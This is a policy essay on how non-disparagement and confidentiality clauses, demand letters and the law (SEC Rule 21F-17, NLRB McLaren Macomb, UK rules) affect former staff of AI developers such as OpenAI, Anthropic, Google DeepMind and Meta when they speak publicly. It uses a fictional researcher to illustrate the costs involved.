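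After the OpenAI papers leaked, *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, compiled an incomplete list of former staff. It estimated that more than 500 people might have signed the company's agreements, and found that five had publicly reported being released. Some people on the list held senior posts in the British and American government institutes that test AI models, where a promise not to criticise OpenAI would matter a great deal.

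The five reports do not show whether the other 495 or so were still bound. OpenAI had begun writing to former staff by then, and someone it had released might not have announced it. Outsiders could not have distinguished that person from someone who was still bound and sworn to secrecy.

Employers have ordinary reasons for secrecy. If one leaver gets six months' pay, the next will ask for it, even if the circumstances are different. A dismissed employee may also prefer that nobody discusses why they were dismissed. These reasons justify keeping the amount and the circumstances private, but they don't explain why a leaver should have to hide her promise not to criticise the company. California makes a similar distinction in section 12964.5, which lets an employer keep the amount of severance secret but forbids separation terms that prevent disclosure of unlawful acts in the workplace.

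Secrecy is easier to detect in a contract review than short deadlines or equity warnings, because reviewers can read any written secrecy clause. They won't see a manager's request to keep the terms "between us", though, and they can't tell from a template how many people have signed it.

### Anthropic's severance agreements

In mid-2024, a few weeks after the OpenAI papers leaked, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, alleged that Anthropic had offered at least one employee a significant financial incentive to promise never to say anything bad about the company or tell anyone about the promise. He relied on private information that he could not share. He added that he did not know of Anthropic withholding vested equity, as OpenAI had threatened to do.

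Readers asked people from Anthropic to deny the practice if they could. One current employee had just reread their contract and found no such agreement in it. The answer was honest but weak evidence, because a promise requested at departure would not appear in a current employee's contract. A former employee who left in June 2023 gave a more useful answer, that Anthropic had never offered them such an agreement, so the practice did not extend to everyone who left.

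Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on the forum that the company had never tied non-disparagement agreements to vested equity, but had included non-disparagement terms by default in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. McCandlish said Anthropic now thought this practice conflicted with its mission and had been removing the terms from its standard agreements since 1 June. McCandlish added that anyone who had signed such terms was free to say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce them against people who raised concerns about safety at the company. McCandlish also expressed regret that some earlier agreements had been "unclear" about whether signers could reveal them.

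Habryka objected that the agreements he knew of had not been unclear at all. In *Neel Nanda's Shortform*, Nanda soon explained that he had left Anthropic in mid-2022 after six months and accepted a cash payment under a separation agreement. He had no equity that could be threatened. The agreement bound both sides to keep "the terms and existence of this agreement" confidential, with a few exceptions, two of which he had requested. That clause is clear, but other versions may have been vaguer, and McCandlish may not have known about this one. In a second comment, McCandlish wrote that Anthropic was not claiming it had never offered a confidential non-disparagement agreement, and that anyone who had signed one was now free to say so.

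The non-disparagement clause that Nanda published barred each side from making any "disparaging or untrue remark" about the other, including Anthropic's directors, officers and employees. It allowed legally protected whistleblowing, as well as reports of crimes to the police and of regulatory breaches to a regulator. A contract reviewer would have given the clause some credit for these exceptions, but the exceptions would not have covered the criticism Nanda made once he was free to speak. He worried that Anthropic was too willing to push AI capabilities forward and worsen the race between developers, and that it had not explained its position clearly enough. He was otherwise broadly a fan of the company and had recommended that friends take safety jobs there. Secret non-disparagement agreements can therefore suppress mild criticism from friendly former staff as well as attacks from hostile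 ones.

His case also shows that good legal advice does not solve the whole problem. Anthropic paid for an independent lawyer, who explained the agreement and negotiated changes for him. Nanda thought this was generous and unusual. It may have been less unusual than he supposed, because the agreement refers to British employment law, under which an employee generally can't waive statutory claims without independent advice. He did not ask the lawyer to challenge the promise of silence. He later wrote that he had undervalued his ability to speak freely and had not seriously considered leaving without signing.

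After the discussion began, Anthropic released Nanda, at his request, from both his non-disparagement and secrecy clauses. The non-disparagement clause was mutual, a kind that OpenAI had excluded from its general release a few weeks earlier. Nanda warned others that he could not guarantee them the same result. Anthropic's general offer was narrower. It let every signer reveal the agreement and raise safety concerns, but McCandlish's statement left open whether Anthropic might still enforce the non-disparagement clause against, say, a complaint about how it treated its staff.

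These agreements put much less pressure on leavers than OpenAI's did, if McCandlish's account is right. Someone who refused to sign gave up new money but kept everything she had already earned. In the earlier example, she would weigh only the $50,000 payment against her freedom to speak. Both clauses are common in the severance templates that American law firms give to start-ups, so Anthropic may have adopted them without much thought. Nobody has published how many people signed, and the secrecy clauses are one reason outsiders could not count them at the time.

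Anthropic has since put its position into its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company's public rules for managing risks from its models. In the section on employee agreements in the 8 July 2026 version, Anthropic promises not to bind current, former or prospective staff to non-disparagement terms that "could impede or discourage" public criticism of its safety record. It also promises that any non-disparagement clause it does offer will not prevent the signer from raising safety concerns or revealing that the clause exists.

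This policy deals with the worst part of the old agreements by letting leavers tell colleagues that they have signed such a clause, but it still permits the clauses. A signer who wants to criticise Anthropic's lobbying or its treatment of a colleague has to decide whether that counts as a safety concern, and she may stay silent rather than risk a breach. The policy also covers only contractual obligations, so it does not address a short deadline or a manager's remark about shares.

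Anthropic could drop the commitment later. Anthropic (2026) lists eight versions of the policy on its web page between September 2023 and May 2026, and the July version was the ninth. But the company promises to publish each new version by the date it takes effect, with a record of the changes, so outsiders would probably notice if it did. It also plans to have an outside reviewer check, about once a year, whether it has kept the policy's main procedural commitments. A reviewer checking this commitment would need the severance agreements that people had signed and the messages that came with them.

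The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Reporting Culture Whistleblowing Track Record* (2025), part of the non-profit's ratings of AI developers, dates Anthropic's public renunciation of the clauses to July 2024. It found no publicly reported whistleblower or retaliation incidents at the company between its summer 2025 ratings and November of that year. This is only mildly reassuring, since effective pressure to stay silent would also keep incidents from becoming public. The institute adds that in September 2025 Anthropic endorsed SB 53, a Californian AI safety law that protects whistleblowers. The Information, a technology news site, reports that Anthropic and other AI companies had lobbied against laws containing such protections, arguing that they could expose trade secrets. Both reports may be right, since Anthropic could have supported SB 53 while opposing other bills.

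### A signer who could not keep her own agreement

Secrecy can go as far as keeping the agreement from the person who signed it. Zelda Perkins worked in Britain in the 1990s as an assistant to the film producer Harvey Weinstein at his company, Miramax. She left when a colleague accused Weinstein of trying to rape her. He denies any sexual contact without consent. Perkins and her colleague went to lawyers expecting to prosecute him but ended up negotiating a settlement. Two decades later she told a House of Commons committee investigating sexual harassment at work that she had signed under pressure, according to the BBC's *Ex-Harvey Weinstein assistant attacks 'immoral' non-disclosure agreements*.

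TheJournal.ie (2018) reported that she could not have a copy of the agreement. She could see a therapist only if the therapist also signed a non-disclosure agreement, and the lawyers told her that she would be responsible if her family or friends revealed what Weinstein had done. According to the whistleblowing charity Protect, the agreement also forbade her to reveal that it existed. If a criminal court called her as a witness, she had to use her "best endeavours" not to disclose information about the harassment.

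Someone in this position has to obey a document from memory. She can't check whether a particular remark would break it, or show the wording to a new lawyer who might tell her part of it is void. The safest course is to assume it forbids everything, so it restrains her more than its actual terms require. Perkins said the experience had left her "trapped in a vortex of fear".

The case involved an alleged crime and a powerful man's personal reputation, and it is not evidence that any AI developer withholds copies. The people who leaked OpenAI's agreements evidently had copies. But the case suggests an easy check for an auditor, who can ask whether each leaver received a complete signed copy and can still open it. Many companies send exit papers through an online signing service, and if the link stops working when a leaver loses her company email account, she could be left without a copy even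 though nobody intended it.

British law has begun to address cases like hers. In a letter of March 2026 to the same parliamentary committee, a minister confirmed that the Employment Rights Act 2025 includes measures to void agreements that silence victims of harassment or discrimination. The Women and Equalities Committee's *Correspondence from Secretary of State for Dept. for Business and Trade* (2026) also mentions a coming consultation on the conditions for such agreements and extending the rules to freelancers. These measures would help a London researcher who wanted to talk about harassment by a manager, but would not obviously help if she wanted to say that her employer had rushed its safety tests.

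## Do legal threats and unused clauses keep former staff silent?

A company can accuse a former employee of breaking the exit papers she signed for as long as they remain in force. The accusation usually comes in a demand letter, like the one that Judith, the fictional researcher, received three weeks after her podcast.

### Demand letters

A typical demand letter runs to two or three pages. The company's lawyer identifies the agreement, quotes a clause and describes the remark that supposedly broke it. The lawyer then makes demands, such as taking down a recording, retracting a statement or signing a new promise not to repeat it, and sets a deadline of perhaps a week or two. The lawyer also warns that the company may otherwise take steps such as seeking a court order, claiming damages or trying to recover severance pay and legal costs. The last sentence usually reserves all the company's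 rights, so the recipient can't assume the company has no further complaints.

Suppose Judith's former employer pays $3,000 for its letter. (All the figures in this example are invented.) The law firm can adapt most of it from an earlier one. Judith's lawyer has more to do. He has to read her agreement, listen to the podcast, work out which remarks were secret and which were merely unflattering, and draft a reply, which costs her $6,000. If she leaves the recording up and the company sues, her defence will cost about $250,000. In the United States each side usually pays its own lawyers, even when it wins. If she thinks there is a 10% chance of a lawsuit, her expected cost of leaving the recording up is:

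$250,000 × 0.10 = $25,000

That figure assumes she would win. Any chance of losing raises it, particularly if her agreement lets the company recover its legal costs, as paragraph 11 of OpenAI's did. She herself gains almost nothing from keeping the recording online. Regulators, customers and the public benefit from hearing how slowly test results reached senior management, but they aren't paying her legal fees. A fairly weak threat can therefore be enough to make her take it down.

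The company may not want a lawsuit either. Suing would cost it a similar amount, lead journalists to listen to the podcast, and let Judith's lawyers request internal documents about the test results. The letter doesn't commit the company to anything, and if Judith gives in, the company gets most of what it wants.

Many demand letters are reasonable. A researcher who has copied training code onto her own laptop would rather receive a letter than be sued without warning, and English courts expect claimants to set out their case in writing before they sue. A letter is harder to defend if the company doesn't believe its claim or demands more than the leaver promised. The law firm told Judith to make no further comment at all, which goes beyond her non-disparagement and confidentiality promises. US securities rules also forbid companies from threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement to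 stop someone reporting to the SEC, but speaking on a podcast doesn't count as reporting to the SEC.

Few of these disputes leave a public trace. Nobody files a demand letter in court unless a lawsuit follows, and a company has little reason to sue a recipient who complies. Settlements are often confidential, and many employment agreements require disputes to go to private arbitration. The recipient could publish the letter, but she may have promised to keep the agreement it quotes secret, and publishing it would risk another letter.

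Outsiders hear mainly about the legal threats that failed, because people silenced by a threat rarely mention it. An AI developer that has no lawsuits against its critics may have sent no threatening letters, or many that worked. Only the company and its law firms have the full count, so an auditor has to ask them for it.

### Meta and Sarah Wynn-Williams

The dispute between Meta and Sarah Wynn-Williams became public because she published first. Her memoir, *Careless People*, came out in March 2025, and within days Meta obtained an order from a private arbitrator that barred her from promoting the book or disparaging the company. Meta is a large AI developer, but Wynn-Williams worked on public policy at Facebook and left in 2017, so her case shows how far a company can go rather than what AI researchers usually face.

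According to Wilkins, the order also required her to retract disparaging comments but left her publisher free to promote the book. The book became a bestseller, so Meta had done little to keep her allegations from readers, but it had stopped her from answering questions about them. She could still speak to legislators, and in April 2025 she testified to a US Senate subcommittee.

Louise Haigh, a British member of parliament, told the House of Commons in September 2025 that Wynn-Williams faced a penalty of $50,000 for each breach and was close to bankruptcy. In *Zuckerberg's increasingly bizarre war on whistleblowers*, Doctorow (2026) puts Meta's total demand at $111 million. Doctorow is a fierce critic of the company, and the figure needs a second source. It would equal 2,220 breaches at $50,000 each, though Meta may have calculated it another way.

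Wynn-Williams sued Meta in June 2026, according to ABC News' *Former executive sues Meta over attempts to 'silence' her memoir, 'Careless People'* (2026). Law360's *Facebook's Ex-Policy Director Sues Meta Over Gag Order* describes her claim that Meta violated her First Amendment rights by going to an arbitrator. The argument is ambitious because the First Amendment restrains the government and Meta is a private company. Maxwell's *Meta Whisteblower Files Lawsuit, Accuses Company of ‘Coercive Surveillance’* (2026) reports that she also argues the promise itself is invalid.

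The surveillance in that headline is an allegation by her lawyers, who say Meta has monitored her speech and associations, including almost constant monitoring of public appearances unrelated to the book. Some monitoring would be unsurprising, since a company that believes someone is breaking an order has to collect evidence, and watching a public talk is the obvious way to do it. But a speaker who knows that the other side's lawyers may be in the audience has to treat anything she says as possible evidence, even at an event about a different subject.

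In November 2026, after about twenty months under an order against "disparaging" remarks, Wynn-Williams described the effect in an essay for the Guardian. She rehearses sentences before saying them and often stops halfway. "You begin, without ever meaning to, to censor yourself," she wrote. She is in a lawsuit and has an interest in describing the harm vividly, and nobody can check what she would otherwise have said. Still, one would expect such an order to have this effect, because she can't know in advance which remarks an arbitrator would consider disparaging. Law360 still called the order preliminary at that point, and she had asked a federal judge to throw it out.

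Meta has a serious case for enforcing the non-disparagement promise its former employee signed, because she accepted the $780,000 payout. Meta told reporters in 2025 that the promise was in the separation agreement she signed when she left in 2017. This fits the payment better than Wilkins's account that she made the promise when she joined. If departing staff could keep the money and break the promise, employers would stop paying for such promises, and people who would rather have the money than the right to criticise would lose out. Meta also calls her book false and defamatory, and the managers it describes have reputations to protect.

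The complaint about falsehood belongs in a defamation suit, where Meta would have to show, under United States law, that particular statements were false. To enforce the clause, it only has to show that they were disparaging. The argument from the bargain is stronger, but it concerns only the two parties. The book alleges, for example, that Facebook targeted vulnerable teenage girls with beauty advertisements, and parents who might want to question the author about that had no say in the bargain.

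The case might encourage a former employee who is determined to criticize the company, because the book sold well and no court has ruled that its author must stay silent permanently. But a researcher with one modest criticism is more likely to notice the twenty months, the legal bills and the nine-figure demand, which could deter her even if Meta never contacts her.

### The lifelong clause at Google DeepMind

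Google says it does not use the clause its London researchers object to. The dispute began with Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at Google DeepMind who resigned on 20 October 2026 over Google's military contracts with the United States and Israel. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that she had joined in 2023 and worked on AI for routing power through the electrical grid. *Google DeepMind* (Radar Digital, 2026) reports that she told the BBC her contract in principle barred her from criticising Google for life, and that she had decided to disregard it.

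Much of what Liguori criticised was already public. She had not worked on Project Nimbus, the cloud-computing contract that Google and Amazon signed with Israel in 2021, and journalists had been writing about it for years, so the main obstacle to that criticism was the non-disparagement clause rather than any promise of confidentiality.

The whistleblower profiled in Breese's *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (2026) had always been prepared for Google to dismiss her over her activism, but she said the risk of "being sued by Google is different". She spoke out anyway, about two weeks before she had any assurance that Google would leave her alone. In Ette Media's *'Public still unaware of Google's complicity'* (2026), she encouraged others to do the same and distinguished between "our perception of the boundaries and the real boundaries".

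The resignations of two DeepMind researchers in October led her colleagues to look at their own contracts, according to *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (IBTimes UK, 2026). Dozens of employees joined an internal discussion of the clause, the Washington Post reported on 3 November. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that many had signed it as a condition of getting the job, so unlike Wynn-Williams they received no separate payment for it.

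Accounts of Google's answer differ. Radar Digital reports that an executive told employees the company "does not apply" the restriction to former staff. Breese writes that the executive said Google will not enforce it. The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* reports that Google doesn't plan to enforce it. The first version describes a practice, the second is a promise, and the third is an intention that could change. The differences may only be paraphrasing, but a former employee deciding whether to give an interview would want to know which one Google meant.

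Two other developers have backed away from similar clauses, and both gave former staff something more definite.

| | OpenAI, May 2024 | Anthropic, mid-2024 | Google, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the company announced it | A letter to former employees | Comments by a co-founder on a public forum | An executive's statement to staff and comments to a newspaper |
| What former staff received | Release from the clause, unless it was mutual | Permission to reveal the agreement and raise safety concerns | An assurance that Google does not enforce the clause |
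| What happened to old contracts | The letter released most signers | At least one signer obtained a release by asking | No change |

Employees want Google to amend the existing contracts, as it has done for new hires. Google would not need anyone's signature to give up a right of its own, so it could send each person a short letter, as OpenAI did. This would be less work than changing several thousand contracts, and it would avoid reopening a clause, which some employers would worry invites negotiation over the rest.

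### Two views of an unused clause

Google's defenders can point out that nobody has produced a case in which the company used the clause against a former DeepMind employee, and that old contracts contain many terms nobody has looked at for years. They can add that some of the protesting staff apparently found the clause only after Liguori left, so it can't have been frightening them before then. On this view, an executive's clear statement settles the matter, and amending the contracts would be a formality.

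An anonymous DeepMind employee took the opposite view: "If it's not enforceable, then the reason is to basically intimidate people." That doesn't necessarily follow, because companies reuse templates, and a lawyer who adds a clause in 2015 may have left by the time anyone asks why it is there. But a clause can still intimidate people without anybody intending it to. Even an employee who has forgotten the clause is likely to reread her contract when she is about to leave and wondering what she may say, and many companies remind leavers of their continuing obligations in the exit letter.

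The clause may also outlast the assurance. An executive can make a promise on Google's behalf today, but a 30-year-old researcher has to think about the company's management in 2050. If Google later tried to enforce the clause, her lawyer could argue that she had relied on the assurance. That argument might well succeed, but she would still have to pay for her defense. In Judith's example, an assurance that cut the chance of a lawsuit from 10% to 2% would reduce the expected cost of speaking from $25,000 to $5,000, and a written release would bring it close to zero.

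Defamation law already covers lies, and confidentiality terms cover secrets, so Google's old clauses add control only over criticism that involves neither. Google says it does not try to stop that kind of criticism. It could say that it keeps the clauses for an extreme case, such as a former employee who spends years spreading lies about colleagues, but defamation law already covers that case.

Breese reports that more than 600 employees, including Liguori, signed a petition to Google's chief executive against the Pentagon contract. Only two DeepMind researchers are known to have resigned over military work in October. Signing a petition is much easier than giving up a job, and most of the 600 still work at Google and have salaries to protect, so the difference should not be attributed to the clause.

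### Research on terms that courts would not enforce

Economists and legal scholars have tested whether a clause can change behaviour when no court would enforce it. Most of this work concerns non-compete clauses, in which an employee promises not to join a competitor for some time after leaving. California and a few other US states refuse to enforce them, but employers there still use them.

*The Behavioral Effects of (Unenforceable) Contracts* (Starr, Prescott and Bishara, 2020) analysed a 2014 survey of about 11,500 people in the US labour force. People with a non-compete were roughly a third less likely to leave for a competitor, and the pattern appeared both in states that enforce the clauses and in states that don't. They searched for jobs as much as other people did and received as many offers, but were less likely to accept one from a competitor. Around two in five of those who turned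 down a competitor named the non-compete as a reason, even where it had no legal force. Their beliefs about whether the employer would sue partly explained their choices.

The survey researchers could not assign non-competes at random. Employers may mainly ask workers who know the most secrets to sign them, and those workers may have other reasons to stay, such as better pay. The researchers adjusted for many differences between workers, but probably not all. Workers' stated reasons for refusing offers help here, because someone who cites the non-compete is not staying only for the salary. However, people can be wrong about their own motives.

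*Subjective Beliefs about Contract Enforceability* (Prescott and Starr, 2024) found that around 70% of people with unenforceable non-competes thought a court would enforce them. The researchers then told some respondents their state's actual law and asked how they would respond to an offer from a competitor. The information changed their beliefs and made them more willing to move, but the clause remained a factor in their decision, even among people who now knew it was void.

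That remaining caution may be sensible. Someone who knows that a clause is void, and that she would win a lawsuit over it, still doesn't know whether she will be sued. She may also dislike breaking a promise, or worry about annoying an employer whose reference she needs. But the survey answers are about hypothetical offers, and people facing a real job offer might be more or less cautious than they were in the survey.

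Tenants behave similarly. *The Harmful Effects of Unenforceable Contract Terms* (Furth-Matzkin, 2019) combined a survey of tenants with an experiment about disputes with a landlord. Some participants read a lease with a void term, which put a cost on the tenant that the law puts on the landlord, and others read a lease without it. Those who read the void term were about eight times as likely to say they would bear the cost. The experiment assigned the leases at random, so the term itself must have caused the difference. But the size of the effect is hard to judge without the underlying percentages, since a rise from 1% to 8% and a rise from 10% to 80% are both eightfold. The dispute was also imaginary, and the sums were small enough that few tenants would have hired a lawyer.

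In *Consumer Psychology and the Problem of Fine-Print Fraud*, Furth-Matzkin and Sommers (2020) asked members of the public about buyers who had signed a contract that contradicted what the seller had told them. The respondents tended to think that the written terms would bind the buyer, even though the law often protects people whom a seller has deceived. A DeepMind leaver is in a comparable position if an executive has told her that she may criticise Google but her signed contract forbids it. If she thinks like those respondents, she will assume that the contract binds her despite the executive's assurance.

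There is much less research on promises of silence. *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence*, by Sockin, Sojourner and Starr, uses Glassdoor reviews of employers to study laws in California, New Jersey and Illinois that stopped employers from using confidentiality agreements to conceal unlawful conduct. After the laws passed, reviews in those states became more negative, particularly in industries where the agreements are common. The study measures what people wrote, which is closer to the question about AI developers than a job move or a repair bill. But Glassdoor reviews are anonymous, and the laws came soon after the #MeToo movement had made people more willing to complain about their employers. Comparing industries partly addresses the problem of timing. No comparable study seems to have measured the effect of non-disparagement clauses on public warnings about safety.

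### Researchers with good lawyers

The most obvious difference between an AI researcher and a typical survey respondent is that the researcher can afford legal advice. The 70% of workers who misunderstood their non-competes made a mistake that a lawyer could correct in an hour. A researcher leaving a large developer with millions of dollars in equity is less likely to make that mistake, so false beliefs should be less common among AI researchers than among the survey's respondents.

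Better legal advice may not make a former employee feel much freer to speak. A California lawyer can tell her that her non-compete is void, but can't say the same of a non-disparagement clause, because courts enforce many of them and the limits of the exceptions are uncertain. If she asks about giving an interview, the lawyer might tell her that a lawsuit is unlikely and that she would probably win. Workers in Prescott and Starr's experiment received a clearer answer and still hesitated. Nanda had an independent lawyer when he left Anthropic and negotiated exceptions, but he still agreed to stay silent.

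The research is also about clauses that courts would refuse to enforce, whereas a court might partly enforce Google's clause, though Google says it won't ask one to. The studies therefore probably understate how much the clause in the DeepMind dispute deters people from speaking. If people hesitate when the law is on their side, they have more reason to hesitate when they are relying on their employer's goodwill.

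Former researchers also have less to gain from ignoring the clause. A worker who defies a non-compete gets a better job, and a tenant who ignores a void term saves the cost of the repair. A former researcher who criticises her old employer usually gets nothing, and may make the next employer nervous. She could therefore easily be deterred from giving an interview by a threat that wouldn't stop her from taking a job with a 20% rise.

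Some differences suggest that AI researchers are harder to silence than other workers. Suing an AI researcher is riskier for a company than suing a sales assistant, because newspapers would cover the case and the public would learn what the researcher had wanted to say. Researchers at the large developers also know each other, and a few dozen people comparing contracts in an internal discussion can quickly correct a false belief. People who resign over safety or military work often care so much about the issue that money matters less to them. Liguori broke the clause while believing that Google might sue, and Kokotajlo left OpenAI without signing when he thought it would cost him his equity.

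Those two are poor guides to how everyone else behaves, because outsiders know of them only because of what they chose to do. The clause is most likely to work on someone with less at stake in the argument, such as a researcher who likes her former colleagues but thinks her old team's tests were a little rushed, and would have said so if a journalist had asked.

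## Does the law judge the wording of an agreement or the employer's conduct?

The law can judge either. When a company sues over a promise of silence, a court mostly reads the clause to decide whether it is valid and whether the speaker broke it. Only a few rules also deal directly with what the employer or its lawyer did to the person who signed. The best known in the United States comes from the SEC, the financial regulator that received the 2024 complaint about OpenAI.

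### The SEC's rule on impeding reports

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 offered rewards and protection to people who report securities violations. The SEC added Rule 21F-17 a year later. Under its first paragraph, as given in eCFR's *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*, "No person may take any action to impede an individual" from contacting the SEC's staff directly about a possible breach of securities law. Such actions include "enforcing, or threatening to enforce, a confidentiality agreement", except for some agreements that protect what a client tells a lawyer.

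The rule's wording is broad. "No person" covers a manager or a founder as well as the company. "Any action" can cover an email or a remark in an exit meeting. Because threats count, a company can break the rule by sending a demand letter, even if it never follows up.

But the rule protects only reports made to the SEC about possible securities violations. Judith's podcast was not a report to the SEC, and her complaint probably doesn't describe a securities violation, because a company can be slow to pass test results to its senior managers without breaking securities law. It would describe one if the company had falsely told investors that senior managers saw every worrying result before a release, and the claim was important enough to affect a decision to invest. This applies to private developers as well as listed ones. If a developer has not misled investors, the rule will not protect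 someone who reports that it released a model its own staff think is dangerous.

### Orders that rested on wording

KBR, an engineering and technology firm, was the first company that the SEC penalised for restrictive language. In some internal investigations, KBR required witnesses to sign a statement warning that they could lose their jobs if they discussed the matter with outsiders without the legal department's approval. Some of these investigations concerned possible securities violations, so a witness who obeyed would have needed KBR's approval before going to the SEC. The SEC (2015) acknowledged no apparent instance in which KBR had stopped anyone from reporting, but it objected to the restriction's "potential chilling effect".

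The latest case concerns Foot Locker, the shoe retailer. Between July 2020 and June 2024, about 148 people signed separation agreements that let them report to the SEC but made them give up any whistleblower award, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Foot Locker, Inc* (2026). Awards can run to millions of dollars, so the waiver removed a strong reason to report. The SEC was not aware of anyone who had stayed silent because of the waiver, or of any attempt by Foot Locker to enforce it.

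Foot Locker began removing the waiver in March 2024, before the SEC contacted the company. But it used several templates, and some contained the waiver until June. A reviewer who asked for "the current agreement" that April could have received a version without the waiver while some departing employees were still signing versions that contained it.

The clause resembles the waiver of recovered money in paragraph 5 of OpenAI's exit agreement. It is less clear whether that waiver extended to whistleblower awards, since the SEC pays them for information and not to settle the informant's own claim.

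A company might fairly object to paying a penalty when nobody can name a person it harmed. The SEC would presumably answer that if it had to find such a person before acting, the clauses that best deter people from reporting would be the least likely to be penalized.

### Cases that rested on acts

The SEC's case against David Hansen was based on his conduct, not on a contract. Hansen was a co-founder and the chief information officer of NS8, which sold fraud-prevention software. In August 2019 an employee told him that NS8 was overstating its number of paying customers. According to SEC (2022), Hansen and the chief executive then removed the employee's access to the company's computer systems, and the chief executive fired the employee later that week. Hansen settled without admitting or denying the findings.

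SEC commissioner Peirce (2022) thought the agency should not have brought the case. In *Statement in the Matter of David Hansen*, she pointed out that the employee had tipped off the SEC before he spoke to Hansen, and that nothing in the order showed Hansen knew about the tip. The chief executive had told Hansen that he had removed some of the employee's privileges but left read-only access "so it looks like an error". The only concrete acts Peirce could find by Hansen himself were logging in to the employee's work computer and leaving it in the chief executive's office with the password. She argued that these acts affected, at most, what the employee could tell the SEC, and that he remained free to talk to it. She also thought a company was entitled to protect its data when an employee threatened, as this one had, to take his allegations to customers and investors.

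Peirce's objection has some force. Every departing employee loses access to the employer's systems, usually on the last day, and nobody would call that impeding a report. The disguise at NS8 is the suspicious part, because a company with an ordinary security reason doesn't need to make a restriction look like a fault. But the remark about disguising the restriction came from the chief executive, and the SEC penalized Hansen. Because Hansen settled, no court decided whether the SEC or Peirce had read the rule correctly.

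A court did rule on Collector's Coffee, a company that planned an online marketplace for collectibles. Between 2014 and 2018, it raised more than $23 million by misleading investors. When some investors complained in 2015, its founder, Mykalai Kontilai, had the company buy back their shares for $50,015, and they promised not to prompt any government investigation. Two other investors sued. In 2017 the company agreed to return their $1.5 million, and they promised not to initiate contact with the SEC or any other regulator.

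By then their lawsuit had attracted the SEC's attention. When SEC staff approached the two investors, the investors cited the agreement and refused to answer questions until the SEC subpoenaed them. The company then sued them for breach of contract, although the agreement expressly allowed them to comply with a subpoena. The company also told other investors about this second lawsuit.

In *United States Securities and Exchange Commission v. Collector's Coffee Inc. et al*, Judge Marrero (2021) found without a trial that the company and Kontilai had broken the rule, because he had the text of both agreements and the defendants had admitted suing and telling other investors about the lawsuit. He rejected their argument that the rule could not apply because the investors had never been their employees.

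In a later decision on penalties, Marrero (2025) counted three violations, one for each agreement and one for the lawsuit, treating the enforcement of an unlawful promise as a separate violation from obtaining it. Kontilai owed $115,231 and the company $576,158 for entering the 2017 agreement, and each owed the same amount again for trying to enforce it. The sums match because the judge applied the same statutory tier to both violations, not necessarily because he thought them equally serious. He set the penalties at about half of what the SEC had requested because the defendants already owed around $70 million for the fraud.

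| Case | What broke the rule | Main evidence | Penalty under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| KBR | A form for witnesses | The form | $130,000 |
| Foot Locker | A waiver in separation agreements | The templates and the number of people who signed | $148,000 |
| David Hansen | Helping to cut off an employee's access | Hansen's exchanges with the chief executive, and their use of company systems | $97,523 |
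| Collector's Coffee and its founder | Two agreements and a lawsuit | The agreements and the defendants' own admissions | $1,862,778 in total |

Only the Collector's Coffee case produced evidence that an agreement had kept anyone quiet, and that evidence was unusually easy to get. The investors had filed a public lawsuit, told the SEC's staff why they wouldn't talk, and then received subpoenas. An auditor has no power to subpoena anyone. The SEC needed much less evidence in the KBR and Foot Locker cases, since it could prove what a form contained by reading it.

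### Enforcement in 2025 and 2026

The SEC has brought few cases under the rule recently. Debevoise's *SEC Blows the Whistle on Foot Locker* (2026), a law firm's note, describes the Foot Locker settlement as the first of its kind since January 2025 and calculates the penalty at $1,000 per agreement. No later case appears to be public. The Collector's Coffee penalties date from March 2025, but the SEC filed that lawsuit in 2019. For comparison, SEC (2026) counted 348 enforcement actions of all kinds in the year to September 2026.

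The one recent settlement concerned wording that the company had already started to correct. Debevoise expects the SEC to keep pursuing language that its staff consider clearly unlawful. A manager who talks a departing employee out of reporting, without putting anything in writing, probably faces less risk of enforcement. No public order under the rule appears to concern an AI developer.

### Offering a severance agreement

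The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) enforces the right of American employees to act together over pay and working conditions. In its 2023 *McLaren Macomb* decision, it held that an employer can break the law by offering certain severance terms, even if the employee refuses them.

The employer, a hospital in Michigan, told a group of furloughed workers in June 2020 that they had permanently lost their jobs. According to the Sixth Circuit's opinion on appeal, *NLRB v. McLaren Macomb* (2024), the hospital gave them severance agreements directly, without involving their union. The agreements contained broad promises of confidentiality and non-disparagement. Foley's *A New NLRB Roadmap for Reversing McLaren Macomb* summarises the board's objection that such terms require employees to give up rights, including the right to discuss their working conditions.

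The decision moved the law towards judging the text, even though the violation is the act of making an offer. Under two 2020 decisions that it overruled, the board had also considered the circumstances of the offer, such as whether the employer was breaking labour law in other ways at the time. From 2023 the terms of the offer were enough to establish a violation. The appeal court upheld the result against the hospital without deciding which approach was right. Fredrikson, a law firm, concluded that offering such terms would probably be unlawful under either approach if the employer had committed another unfair labour practice.

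The decision may not survive. The board's acting general counsel withdrew the official guidance on it in February 2025, according to Venable's *Will the NLRB Revisit McLaren Macomb?* (2026), but that did not change the law. The board itself applied the decision in April 2026 because it lacked the three-member majority it traditionally needs to overturn a precedent, according to Franczek's *NLRB Maintains McLaren Severance Agreement Standard for Now*. In May, an administrative judge relied on the decision to find severance terms at a company called Detrex unlawful. A third Republican member has since joined the board, and on 26 August the general counsel, Crystal Stowe Carey, asked it to reverse the decision, according to Benesch, another law firm. If the board returns to its 2020 approach, an employer's behaviour around the offer will matter more than it does now, and the wording less.

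The board can protect many AI researchers. Thompson Coburn's *Employer-Friendly NLRB Change Seemingly on the Horizon* (2026) points out that the right covers non-supervisory employees, including those without a union. It covers safety as a working condition, which would help a technician worried about a laboratory more than a researcher worried about what a model might do to the public. Still, the board judges how broad the clause is, so if Judith was not a supervisor, it could find her non-disparagement clause unlawful without considering what she said on the podcast. But she would have had to file a charge within six months of the offer, and she recorded the podcast about ten months after it.

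### The English regulator's warning to solicitors

The closest match to the pressures Judith faced is a warning notice about lawyers' use of non-disclosure agreements from the Solicitors Regulation Authority, which regulates solicitors in England and Wales. The regulator published the notice in March 2018, a few months after Zelda Perkins publicly broke her own agreement, and has revised it since.

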